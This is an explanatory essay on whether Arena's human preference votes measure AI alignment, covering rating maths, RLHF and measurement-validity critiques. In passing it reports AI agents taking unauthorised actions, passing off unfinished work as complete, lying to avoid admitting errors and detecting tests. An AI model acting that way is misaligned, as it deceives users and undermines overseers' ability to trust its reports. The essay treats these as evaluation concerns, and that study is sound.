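# Human preference votes as a measure of AI alignment

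## How votes between two answers become a model's score

Human preference voting is a way to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person puts one question to two models, reads both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and votes for the better one. The best-known collector of these votes is Arena, a public website that turns them into a ranking. On 22 November 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena's founders presented it as a way to evaluate how well models align with human preferences, but researchers disagree about how much such a ranking shows about alignment.

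### One vote from start to finish

Suppose a tenant wants help with an email asking a landlord to return a deposit. The tenant opens Arena, which doesn't supply questions, and types the request in their own words. The site picks two models, hides their names and shows their answers side by side. The tenant can vote for either answer, "tie" or "both are bad". If neither answer stands out, the tenant can continue the conversation with both models and vote later. After the vote, the site reveals the names and picks a new pair of models for the tenant's next message. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. An answer sometimes reveals which model wrote it, so the site also excludes conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker.

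Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who set out the method in *Chatbot Arena*, preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because they thought it would be hard to get so many different people to follow one marking scheme. However, a vote records only which answer won, not by how much or why. Most votes also concern short conversations. The data up to January 2024 contain about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and 77% were in English.

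Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and partner universities launched the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, under the name of their group, LMSYS. The launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), reported 4,700 votes on nine models after the first week, with the group's own chatbot, Vicuna, in first place. The project became a company in 2025, traded for a while as LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. It earns its income by selling evaluations to model developers and other firms. Arena now runs separate rankings for images, video, web development and search. In June 2026 it added one for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. It computes that ranking from events during the work, such as a user's complaints or a failed command, rather than votes between two answers.

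Since March 2026, Arena has turned one in ten of its one-model chats into a comparison between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted the votes from these comparisons, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These votes tend to come from chats with longer, harder prompts and earlier conversation attached. Users can skip the choice, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote from these comparisons names a winner.

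### The contrast with a fixed benchmark

A fixed benchmark is a set of questions that its makers choose in advance and score against known answers or written criteria. GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, is a typical one. A problem of this type might read, "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" A program checks the model's final number against the answer key, which in this case is 26. The model's score is the share of problems it gets right. The scoring doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and anyone can run the same problems again at little cost. The tenant's email can't be scored this way because it has no answer key.

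Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations by where the questions come from and what counts as success. GSM8K has a fixed set of questions with known answers. Codeforces, a site for programming contests, supplies new questions with known answers every week. MT-Bench has a fixed set of open-ended questions and uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades the replies in place of a person. Arena takes new questions from its users, who also decide which answer is better.

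### From votes to ratings

The simplest score would be the win rate, the share of decisive votes that a model wins. Its weakness is that a model which mostly meets feeble opponents will look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry method, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every language model a single strength and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two strengths. If A has strength x and B has strength y, then

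P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x)).

When two models have equal strengths, the predicted chance that model A wins is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's strength increases relative to the other model's. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction, so the strengths show how models in the pool compare with each other, but not how good the pool is as a whole.

Fitting the formula means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, the fit sets their strengths 0.41 apart, the natural logarithm of 60/40, because the formula gives A exactly a 60% chance at that gap. If B also wins 60 of 100 against a third model, C, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so the formula gives A a 69% chance against C even if no voter has compared the two. The site can therefore rank hundreds of models without collecting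 many votes on every pair. If voters do compare A with C and split evenly, no three strengths can reproduce all three results, and the fit is the compromise with the smallest overall error. Whether a single scale can represent people's preferences is disputed. The formula can also include extra terms, some of which Arena uses for style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

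The formula covers only wins and losses, so the site counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS's December 2023 post *Chatbot Arena* explains. Strictly speaking, the formula then predicts an expected score, which is a model's wins plus half its ties, as a share of all votes between the pair.

That post also announced the switch to Bradley–Terry. Until then the site had used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the same curve but corrects the ratings after every game:

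new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

K is 4 by default in a copy of the site's early code on the model- and code-sharing platform Hugging Face. At that setting, a win over an equal opponent adds 2 points and a win over a far stronger one adds nearly 4. Elo gives recent games more weight than old ones, so the same games in a different order produce different ratings. Weighting recent games more suits chess players, who improve and decline. A language model mostly stays the same between votes, and the site has the full record of votes, so LMSYS saw no need to let the order matter. The group had already been shuffling the votes 1,000 times to steady its Elo ratings, but this workaround made the error margins wider than they should have been. Switching to Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes at once, hardly changed the ratings but made them more stable and improved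 the error margins.

The new method assumes that a model stays the same, but companies can alter a model behind its public interface without notice. The site therefore began to rate dated versions separately. Of two GPT-4 versions it had treated as one, the older scored 1201 and the newer 1152. LMSYS was not sure why. Voters may really have preferred the older version, but the mix of voters and prompts might also have changed between the two periods.

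Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, because the site has at times favoured pairs whose order was still uncertain and because new models arrive with few votes. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the site seldom chose, so that the ratings estimate what would happen if all pairs met equally often. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of how much the imbalance matters. Researchers used several rating systems to rank models from part of two collections of votes, one of them from Arena, and compared the rankings with the win rates in the rest. Glicko, a system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results, especially with uneven numbers of comparisons. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every model had about the same number of comparisons. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*,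 the public release of Arena's current software, includes a further reweighting step for models with fewer votes.

Each rating has a margin, such as ±5, that marks a 95% confidence interval. If the site repeatedly collected new votes from the same kinds of people asking the same kinds of questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rating that an unlimited number of votes would produce. Chiang and colleagues calculate the margin with a method that stays correct in large samples even when real votes depart from the Bradley–Terry curve. Margins shrink as votes accumulate, and the site requires at least 1,000 votes before it ranks a model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The interval accounts for random variation in which votes were collected, but not for a change in who votes or a habit that all voters share.

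### What a gap of 18 points means

Published ratings use a scale like that of chess. The site stretches the strengths and adds 1,000, and for two ratings a and b the usual formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400)).

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's results from the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers the week from 31 August to 6 September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking at 1507 ±5, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 Max was twelfth at 1489 ±5. The 18-point gap gives the leader an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)), or about 52.6%, against the twelfth-place model, where 50% would mean no difference between them.

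Because of the ties, the leader's share of decisive votes (those that aren't ties) would be slightly higher. Arena also publishes a ranking that excludes ties, in which the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes. If a quarter of the votes between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 Max were ties, the leader would win about 40% of the votes and lose about 35%, so it would win 53 or 54 of every 100 decisive votes.

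The 52.6% figure is almost certainly right, although Arena's own documentation leaves some doubt about the scale. In a technical post, Arena says it multiplies the strengths by 400, but the formula beside that statement uses e instead of 10, which would lower the leader's expected score to 51.1%. However, Zheng and colleagues specified a base-10 curve at the launch, and the early code on Hugging Face uses a base of 10 and a scale of 400. The published margins also support base 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 5,125 votes and a margin of ±9 in the September table, and sampling error on that many votes would be roughly ±10 points with base 10 and ±22 with base e.

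Later rankings have looked similar at the top. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 and the twelfth model had 1498, which gives the leader an expected score of 54.2% against it. Differences become clear only when the rating gap is larger. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, had 1305 on the same day, which gives it an expected score of about 22% against the leader.

Arena shows how uncertain the order is by printing a rank spread beside each model, the best and worst place it could hold given every model's margin of error. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Claude Fable 5's interval in September was 1502 to 1512, and five other models in the digest's table had intervals that reached above 1502, so it could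 have been as low as sixth. Kimi K3 Max's interval was 1484 to 1494, and only four models had intervals entirely above that, so its best place was fifth. Arena counts two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap. By that rule, Claude Fable 5 in first place and Kimi K3 Max in twelfth were tied, even though their score intervals do not overlap.

### The same comparison in training

Developers also use choices between two answers to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, often paid raters, first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model scores each answer to a prompt, and training adjusts it until the difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. This step commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula,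 as Arena does, but with a strength for each answer instead of each language model. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

A chatbot that enters Arena has usually already learned from one group's comparisons, and the group that votes on its answers can be very different. Chiang and colleagues count 338,704 conversations from 143 people in a well-known set of training comparisons from Anthropic, while Arena's 243,329 conversations of January 2024 came from 90,051 people.

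### Reliability, validity and two meanings of alignment

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is very reliable. You can use it to check whether a diet is working, because the error cancels when you subtract last month's reading from this month's, but not to find the exact weight you need to work out a dose of medicine. It therefore makes little sense to call the scale itself valid or invalid, only the conclusions drawn from it. Arena's ±5 concerns reliability. For validity, the conclusion that Arena's voters like a model's answers and the conclusion that the model is aligned each need their own support.

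"Aligned" also has a narrow and a broad meaning. In the narrow sense, called preference alignment, a model gives answers that people prefer. Chiang and colleagues use this sense when they write of alignment with human preferences. In the broad sense, a model acts as people intend and would endorse, even when nobody is checking. The tenant's vote is evidence about preference alignment, while alignment in the broad sense covers whether the same model, given access to the tenant's mailbox, would send the email without asking.

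*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a paper on testing alignment through behaviour, uses the broad meaning of alignment. It argues that a model's statements about its values are poor evidence, since a model may call honesty important and still lie to avoid admitting an error. It calls for tests in which good conduct requires the model to give something up, such as a goal that conflicts with deferring to people. Arena moved partway in this direction in October 2026, when it added an Alignment Index built from records of agents at work. The index tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and unfinished work that an agent passes off as complete.

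## The view that votes are the best evidence of alignment with users

Arena's founders, among them Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica, think the way to find out whether a model gives people what they want is to ask its users. Developers had already done something similar with paid raters. In the two years before Arena opened, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported people's choices between answers as a measure of alignment.

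### Paid raters' choices as a measure of alignment

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". To compare Anthropic's models, they had contractors talk with two at once and choose the more helpful and honest reply at each turn. The researchers randomly labelled the replies A and B, and slowed the faster model to match the other so that contractors couldn't identify a model by its speed. They used about 6,000 choices to calculate an Elo score for each model, as a measure of how helpful and honest the contractors found it.

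An appendix to the same paper describes alignment more generally as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same order. Comparisons are a natural measure of alignment under that definition, because each choice between two answers reveals a small part of a person's ranking. However, the researchers left open whether the relevant ranking reflects people's actual preferences, idealised preferences or wellbeing.

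Askell and colleagues were also cautious about what the contractors could perceive. Scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the result on the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

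Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI gave comparisons a more central place in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They wanted models to act as users intend. Since a prompt can be ambiguous, they relied on paid raters to judge how well an answer met the intention behind it, and wrote that "our main metric is labeler preference ratings". About 40 contractors judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers and preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of contractors, who had supplied none of the training comparisons, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned its trainers' tastes.

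Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate votes on helpfulness and harmfulness. In some of Anthropic's conversations, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people can easily say which answer is better but would struggle to write that judgement as rules for a program.

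A reward model trained mainly on choices about helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting choices about harm, and the reverse was also true, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. Bai and colleagues suspected that methods other than human feedback would work better for honesty. Ouyang and colleagues tested truthfulness separately, by checking how often a model made up facts. These developers treated comparisons as good evidence of helpfulness, but none used them as their only test of alignment.

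The raters at Anthropic and OpenAI also differed from ordinary users. Anthropic's contractors wrote their own requests, but as paid work. OpenAI's prompts came from real customers, but someone else judged the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater might misread what the customer had wanted. On Arena, unpaid users judge the answers to their own requests.

### The argument for asking users

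The argument starts with requests that have many good answers, such as the tenant's email about the deposit. Chiang and colleagues say that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes doesn't exist. Such requests seem to be common among OpenAI's customers. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public test sets favour the latter two because a program can score them easily.

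Some answers to an open-ended question serve the person who asked better than others. A tenant trying to recover a deposit knows whether the landlord is a family friend, how many reminders have gone unanswered and whether a court claim is a serious option. The tenant can judge an answer by these details without putting them into words. Someone who writes a benchmark question about a deposit has to invent the details or guess which ones matter.

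People also want different things from the same request. One tenant may want a firm email and another a friendly one, and they might never agree on how to score emails. They can still vote, because each only has to choose which of two emails they prefer.

Questions in a public benchmark often end up in the text that developers use for training, which researchers call contamination. A model can then score well on questions it has already seen. When a user types a new request, the model has no memorised answer to repeat.

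Finally, a vote directly records what people prefer, which a benchmark score can only approximate. The founders' group thought that the benchmarks of the time did this badly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper from the group, reports that users strongly preferred chat models trained on human feedback to the raw models they were built from. Yet MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and HELM, a broad suite of tests, could not effectively distinguish between the two. The paper attributes this to benchmarks that test core abilities on narrow tasks and largely ignore whether a model follows instructions over a conversation.

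The earlier work from OpenAI and Anthropic partly supports this. Training on human feedback made both companies' models more popular with raters but had mixed effects on benchmark scores. Bai and colleagues found that it improved their larger models' scores on most of the standard tests they tried. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several, including reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered only part of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. They also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public test tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time on customers' prompts. Training on benchmark-style tasks was therefore a poor substitute for training on people's choices, at least for models of that period and for what those customers wanted.

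### How varied and how new the prompts are

The argument would be weak if Arena's users all asked the same few things. To check, Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar prompts have similar lists. A clustering program then put similar prompts into groups of at least 32, and GPT-4 Turbo read ten examples from each group and named it. This produced 600 topics, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions, though the exact number depends on settings such as the minimum group size. The largest topic accounted for only about 1% of the prompts, and no single subject dominated.

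Varied prompts help rank models only if some of them separate strong models from weak ones. The researchers took 30 prompts from each of several topics and compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker open model from Meta. GPT-4 won about 97% of the time on game programming in Python, 87% on a harder kind of C and C++ programming, 73% on database queries, 67% on poetry and only 53% on film recommendations.

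An LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, decided these contests, because the researchers wanted to test the prompts separately from the voters. The win rates therefore don't show that voters notice the same differences. With 30 prompts per topic, sampling error is about 18 percentage points either way for a result near 50%, so the film result fits either no difference between the models or a moderate one. The gap between films and game programming is much too large to be due to chance. Because of that gap, a model's overall rating depends on how many people ask about each topic.

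Chiang and colleagues then built a fixed test from challenging user prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the test showed a wider gap between the leading commercial models and the best open ones than MT-Bench did. At least some user prompts are therefore hard enough to make a demanding test.

In *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, Arena also measured how many prompts were new, using 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. Arena counted two prompts as duplicates if the lists of numbers representing them were similar enough, with a cut-off it chose by reading examples. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no close match on any previous day, and under 1% of all prompts matched a question in a popular benchmark.

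Many of the repeats were harmless. About 2% of prompts were some version of "hi", and Arena removes duplicates of these before computing the ranking. Other users put the same question to several pairs of models in turn, although the 75% figure ignores repeats within a day. Well-known trick questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", matter more for memorisation. These became more common in August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. A developer could easily prepare a model for them, but they were a small share of prompts.

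### Arena's case in 2026

Arena's leaders now claim more than the 2024 paper did. In *$100M in eight months*, a post to users dated 29 June 2026, Angelopoulos told them that by voting they were "guiding AI towards your values". He compared the site to a democracy, where "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". On this view, votes measure what people want and also give them some influence over what developers build. Developers who want to rank highly have a reason to make models that users like, and Arena also works with them on evaluating their models.

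The same post reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, all by the company's own count. The November 2026 text ranking used 9.2 million votes, so most of the 82 million belong to Arena's other rankings or don't count towards any.

Arena has a commercial interest in the value of its votes. Angelopoulos announced that its annual revenue was running at $100 million, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that he sees the company as competing for the same money as firms that supply human raters for training.

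When Arena announced new funding in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, it also argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. It called for a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use and behaves as people expect. The statement appears in Chinese in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has an advantage here because requests from real users should be harder for a model to recognise as a test. Its neutrality is less clear, since the developers it ranks are among its paying customers.

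This later case no longer relies on votes alone. In July 2026 Arena launched a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as preference. The Alignment Index, which followed in October, compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. The failures it covers include attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, an error that a user who likes the answer could easily miss.

### What the argument takes for granted

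Votes are the best evidence of what users prefer only if Arena's voters bring requests similar to those people make elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts on a chat site might not resemble those in companies or specialised fields. Voters must also recognise which answer serves their purpose better and choose it for that reason. In the researchers' own check, voters agreed with expert raters in most cases. One ranking must also be able to represent many people who want different things. Finally, it must be difficult for a developer or a group of voters to raise a model's rating without making its answers better for users. Fresh prompts prevent only one way of doing this, which is memorising answers.

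Inferring alignment in the broad sense from preference requires two further assumptions. The first is that the answer people like when they read it is also the one that serves them and that they would still endorse later. The second is that the behaviour that matters is visible in the answer, because the voter has little else to go on. Chiang and colleagues made a narrower claim in 2024. They wrote that their study assessed how helpful models are but overlooked safety, which they thought needed a parallel form of evaluation.

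## The view that votes support only narrower claims

Many researchers who study measurement, and some who work with Arena's data, accept that votes contain information about what people like, but don't take them as proof of alignment. They think each conclusion drawn from the votes needs its own evidence. Most of these researchers write about AI evaluation in general, but their argument applies directly to preference votes.

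*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's votes to examine whether people's standards for chatbots rise over time. Votes suit this narrow question well, even if they don't measure alignment. Voters can't judge a model by its reputation, and the same models stay on Arena for many months. Many of these models are fixed versions, so if voters become harsher towards one, the reason must lie in the voters, their prompts or the competing models.

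### What it takes to support a conclusion

The approach comes from educational testing. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treated validation as checking the argument that leads from a score to a conclusion. Suppose a student gets 16 out of 20 on a written French placement test. The school has to mark the answers correctly. It then assumes that the student would do about as well on similar questions, that such questions reflect how well the student copes in French outside the classroom, and that a student at this level belongs in the intermediate class. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) lists these steps as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. A longer test would make the generalisation safer, but it wouldn't show that written answers reflect spoken French.

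Two philosophers of science, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to AI. They write the argument as

M ∧ A → I,

which means that the measurement M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. Researchers should state the inference, list its assumptions, look for evidence for and against each one, and then cut the inference back to what the evidence supports. Following Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, the conclusion may fail too, however strong the others are.

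One of their examples is ImageNet, a test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the test with new pictures collected in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore fairly good for predicting which of two models will be more accurate on other pictures, but poor for predicting how accurate a model will be.

A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Measurement to Meaning* with a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The model can probably also solve textbook linear algebra exercises, but its success is much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a person, which also takes common sense and adaptability. They also warn against dismissing a test because it can't support a grand claim, since it may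 still support a modest one. By the same logic, Arena's votes would still be useful even if they provided no evidence about alignment.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat evaluating AI as a problem of social-science measurement. Social scientists who measure a broad idea such as democracy first narrow it to an explicit definition, then design a questionnaire or scoring rule and collect data. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often skip the definition. Two popular stereotype benchmarks, for instance, relied on crowdworkers who had only a loose definition and had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

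Arena also lets each voter decide what "better" means. That makes sense for learning what voters prefer, but it is a problem if someone reads the result as a measure of alignment, because nobody defined alignment for the voters or asked them to judge it.

### Fixed benchmarks face the same demand

Fixed benchmarks often fall short of this standard too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. The review focused on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about an abstract quality such as reasoning or harmlessness.

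About 78% of the papers defined the quality they wanted to measure, but almost half of these definitions were open to dispute. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem. About half of the papers (53%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing, and only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

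Arena does better than most of these benchmarks because it publishes a margin of error for every rating and its prompts come from people who want an answer. But Bean and colleagues also advise anyone who uses human raters to describe who the raters are and to report differences between groups. That is harder for a website open to anyone than for a researcher who recruits a panel.

The review uses GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as an example. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they are more cautious about treating a high score as evidence of logical reasoning. Models also do significantly worse on new problems of the same type, probably because they saw some of the originals in training. The gap between test and use can be even greater in medicine. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model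 Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, cite research in which scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with models' clinical performance. Even when a test has an answer key, researchers still need evidence for what the total score means.

### Five claims, from one vote to alignment

For Arena, the route from a vote to a conclusion about alignment passes through five claims:

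1. This voter preferred this answer.
2. Arena's voters tend to prefer this model's answers to their own prompts.
3. People in general would prefer its answers.
4. They would still prefer them if they knew about the errors and the consequences.
5. The model is aligned, also where nobody looks.

A single vote is usually good evidence of what that voter preferred, but some people vote without a real preference. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of these, although the two answers were often nearly the same. A researcher could test how stable such choices are by showing the same person the same answers again in the opposite order. Random choices do limited damage to a ranking because they mostly pull win rates towards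 50%, but a habit that many voters share is more serious because it doesn't average out.

Arena can show that its voters tend to prefer a model only if it collects enough votes, samples its usual traffic fairly, and tests a model that wasn't selected or trained to do well on that sample. The published margins of error account only for the number of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines one threat to the other conditions, that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result.

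A tendency across all prompts can also hide large differences between topics. Jung and colleagues ranked the models within each of 53 topics and measured how closely each ranking matched the overall one, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for questions about home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. The overall ranking would have been little help to someone choosing a model for that work.

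A claim about people in general needs a sample of people and requests that resembles the population. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to name that population and explain how they sampled from it, but Arena's sample is whoever visits and votes. Chiang and colleagues describe the prompts in their introduction as "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications", which is hard to reconcile with their own warning about hobbyists and researchers. Later data support the warning, as about 30% of the prompts Jung and colleagues studied concerned programming and software development.

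The mix of topics can decide which model comes out ahead. Suppose model A wins 60% of programming comparisons against model B but only 46% of all others. If 30% of prompts are about programming, A wins 50.2% overall. If only 10% were, A would win 47.4% and B would be ahead. Researchers can correct for this by giving some topics more weight, and Jung and colleagues built a tool for doing so. It is harder to correct for voters whose tastes differ from everyone else's, especially if nobody knows who the voters are. The ImageNet results give some hope that a ranking can stay the same when the sample changes, but the differences between topics on Arena are a good reason to check. People may also disagree so much that no single ranking represents them.

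Researchers have to check the facts to find out whether people would still prefer an answer once they knew its errors. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students do this with a search engine for a small sample of votes, and the students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other more often, and the researchers attributed the gap mostly to voters' mistakes and the factual errors they missed. Fact-checking doesn't cover the consequences of using an answer. The tenant who asked for help with a deposit might like a stern email and regret it when the landlord stops replying. Researchers would have to return to voters weeks later or record how things turned out to capture such regrets.

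Even fully informed voters can judge only the answers they read. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that a score is no evidence about the parts of the work that nobody checked. If a grader checks only whether a program runs, a high score doesn't show what the program did to the rest of the computer. A claim that a model is aligned where nobody looks therefore needs tests of its conduct, including cases where it could break a rule unnoticed. Chiang and colleagues, who acknowledged that they had overlooked safety, report that the site's filter flagged only 3% of requests as unsafe. At that rate, dangerous requests would have had little influence on the ranking even if voters had judged the answers perfectly.

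Measurement researchers would also want to compare Arena's ratings with other measures. If the ratings reflect alignment, they should agree with good independent tests of alignment (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). General capability is the obvious rival explanation for high ratings, since a more capable model may win more votes whether or not it is aligned. *Auto-Arena* (2024), a paper on automated evaluation, treats Arena's scores as a trustworthy indicator of both human preferences and general capabilities. If ratings rise with either alignment or capability, a high rating isn't enough to tell which one a model has.

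### "Model X is better aligned because it ranks first"

Arena's votes show what its voters tend to prefer, but calling the top-ranked model aligned also requires evidence about other people, informed preferences and conduct that voters don't see. Even the ranking can be uncertain. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in September 2026, but the margin of error allowed for sixth place. Ratings are also relative, so the top model could be the best of a badly aligned group. The votes do support a narrower claim, that Arena's voters slightly preferred Claude Fable 5's answers to those of the model in twelfth place.

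The missing steps matter when someone cites the leading model's ranking as evidence that it is well aligned. None of this shows that the model is badly aligned, and tests of its conduct could provide good evidence of its alignment without any votes.

How much evidence a person needs also depends on the decision. A tenant who wants help with emails can reasonably try the model that Arena's voters like, and will soon notice if it writes badly. A company planning to give a model access to its customers' mailboxes needs to know how it behaves when nobody is monitoring it. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a rule for making decisions should reflect the benefits and drawbacks, be fair to different groups and not harm the wider system. Always choosing the top model could harm the wider system if it encouraged developers to pursue votes and neglect other qualities.

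Some theorists think validity is a property of the test itself and depends on whether the quality being measured causes the scores. For Arena, the question would be whether differences in alignment cause differences in votes. Researchers could investigate this by comparing models that are equally capable but behave differently when unobserved. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as compatible.

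A more practical objection is that existing evaluations work reasonably well and everyone already uses them. Wallach and colleagues reply that this is no longer enough now that AI systems are entering more areas of life. Their reply is more convincing for claims about safety than for choosing a chatbot to help with emails. They also admit that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, though they say the standard should be higher when more is at stake. Two people could therefore agree on what evidence votes fail to provide for a claim about alignment, and still disagree about how much more is needed before accepting the claim.

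## The view that preference is the wrong test of alignment

Measurement researchers want more evidence before they infer alignment from votes, but some philosophers and AI researchers think no amount of evidence about preferences would be enough. Suppose Arena had unlimited votes from a perfect sample of users, with no careless voting or manipulation. Its ratings would then show exactly which model's answers people prefer, but these critics would still deny that the ratings show which model is best aligned, because they think being aligned is different from being preferred.

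Critics of preference as a test of alignment are challenging a common assumption. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 alignment papers, found that most don't define human values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### Six possible targets for alignment

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that people might want a model to be aligned with. These often lead to the same answer, but not always. Suppose a tenant tells a model, "Write the harshest email you can to get my deposit back. Say the burn on the worktop was there when I moved in." The tenant made the burn with a hot pan, and doesn't know that the landlord has photographs of the unmarked worktop from the day they moved in. The tenant will need a reference from this landlord. When a model has offered several drafts in the past, the tenant has always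 picked the angriest one.

| Target | The model does | The email |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the tenant literally asks | As harsh as possible, with insults, empty threats and the false claim |
| Expressed intentions | what the tenant means | Firm enough to get the money back, with the false claim |
| Revealed preferences | what the tenant's behaviour suggests they prefer | Angry, like the drafts the tenant picked before, with the false claim |
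| Informed preferences | what the tenant would want if rational and informed | Firm, but without the false claim, which the photographs would expose |
| Interests | what is objectively best for the tenant | Polite, to protect the reference as well as the deposit |
| Values | what is morally right, by the individual's or society's standards | Honest about the burn, asking for the deposit minus the repair |

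A preference vote is most like a revealed preference because it is a choice, though it is also a stated opinion about which answer is better. Gabriel's main objections to revealed preferences apply to votes too. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, or because they care too little about the future. They sometimes want to control or hurt other people. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so a tenant who has never got a deposit back may be delighted with an email that asks for only half of it.

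Aligning AI with informed preferences would correct mistakes that come from ignorance. But if the landlord had taken no photographs, a fully informed tenant might well want the lie. Gabriel refers here to David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one. The lie might also be in the tenant's interest, as theft can be in a thief's. Only the last target rules out the lie even when no one could expose it.

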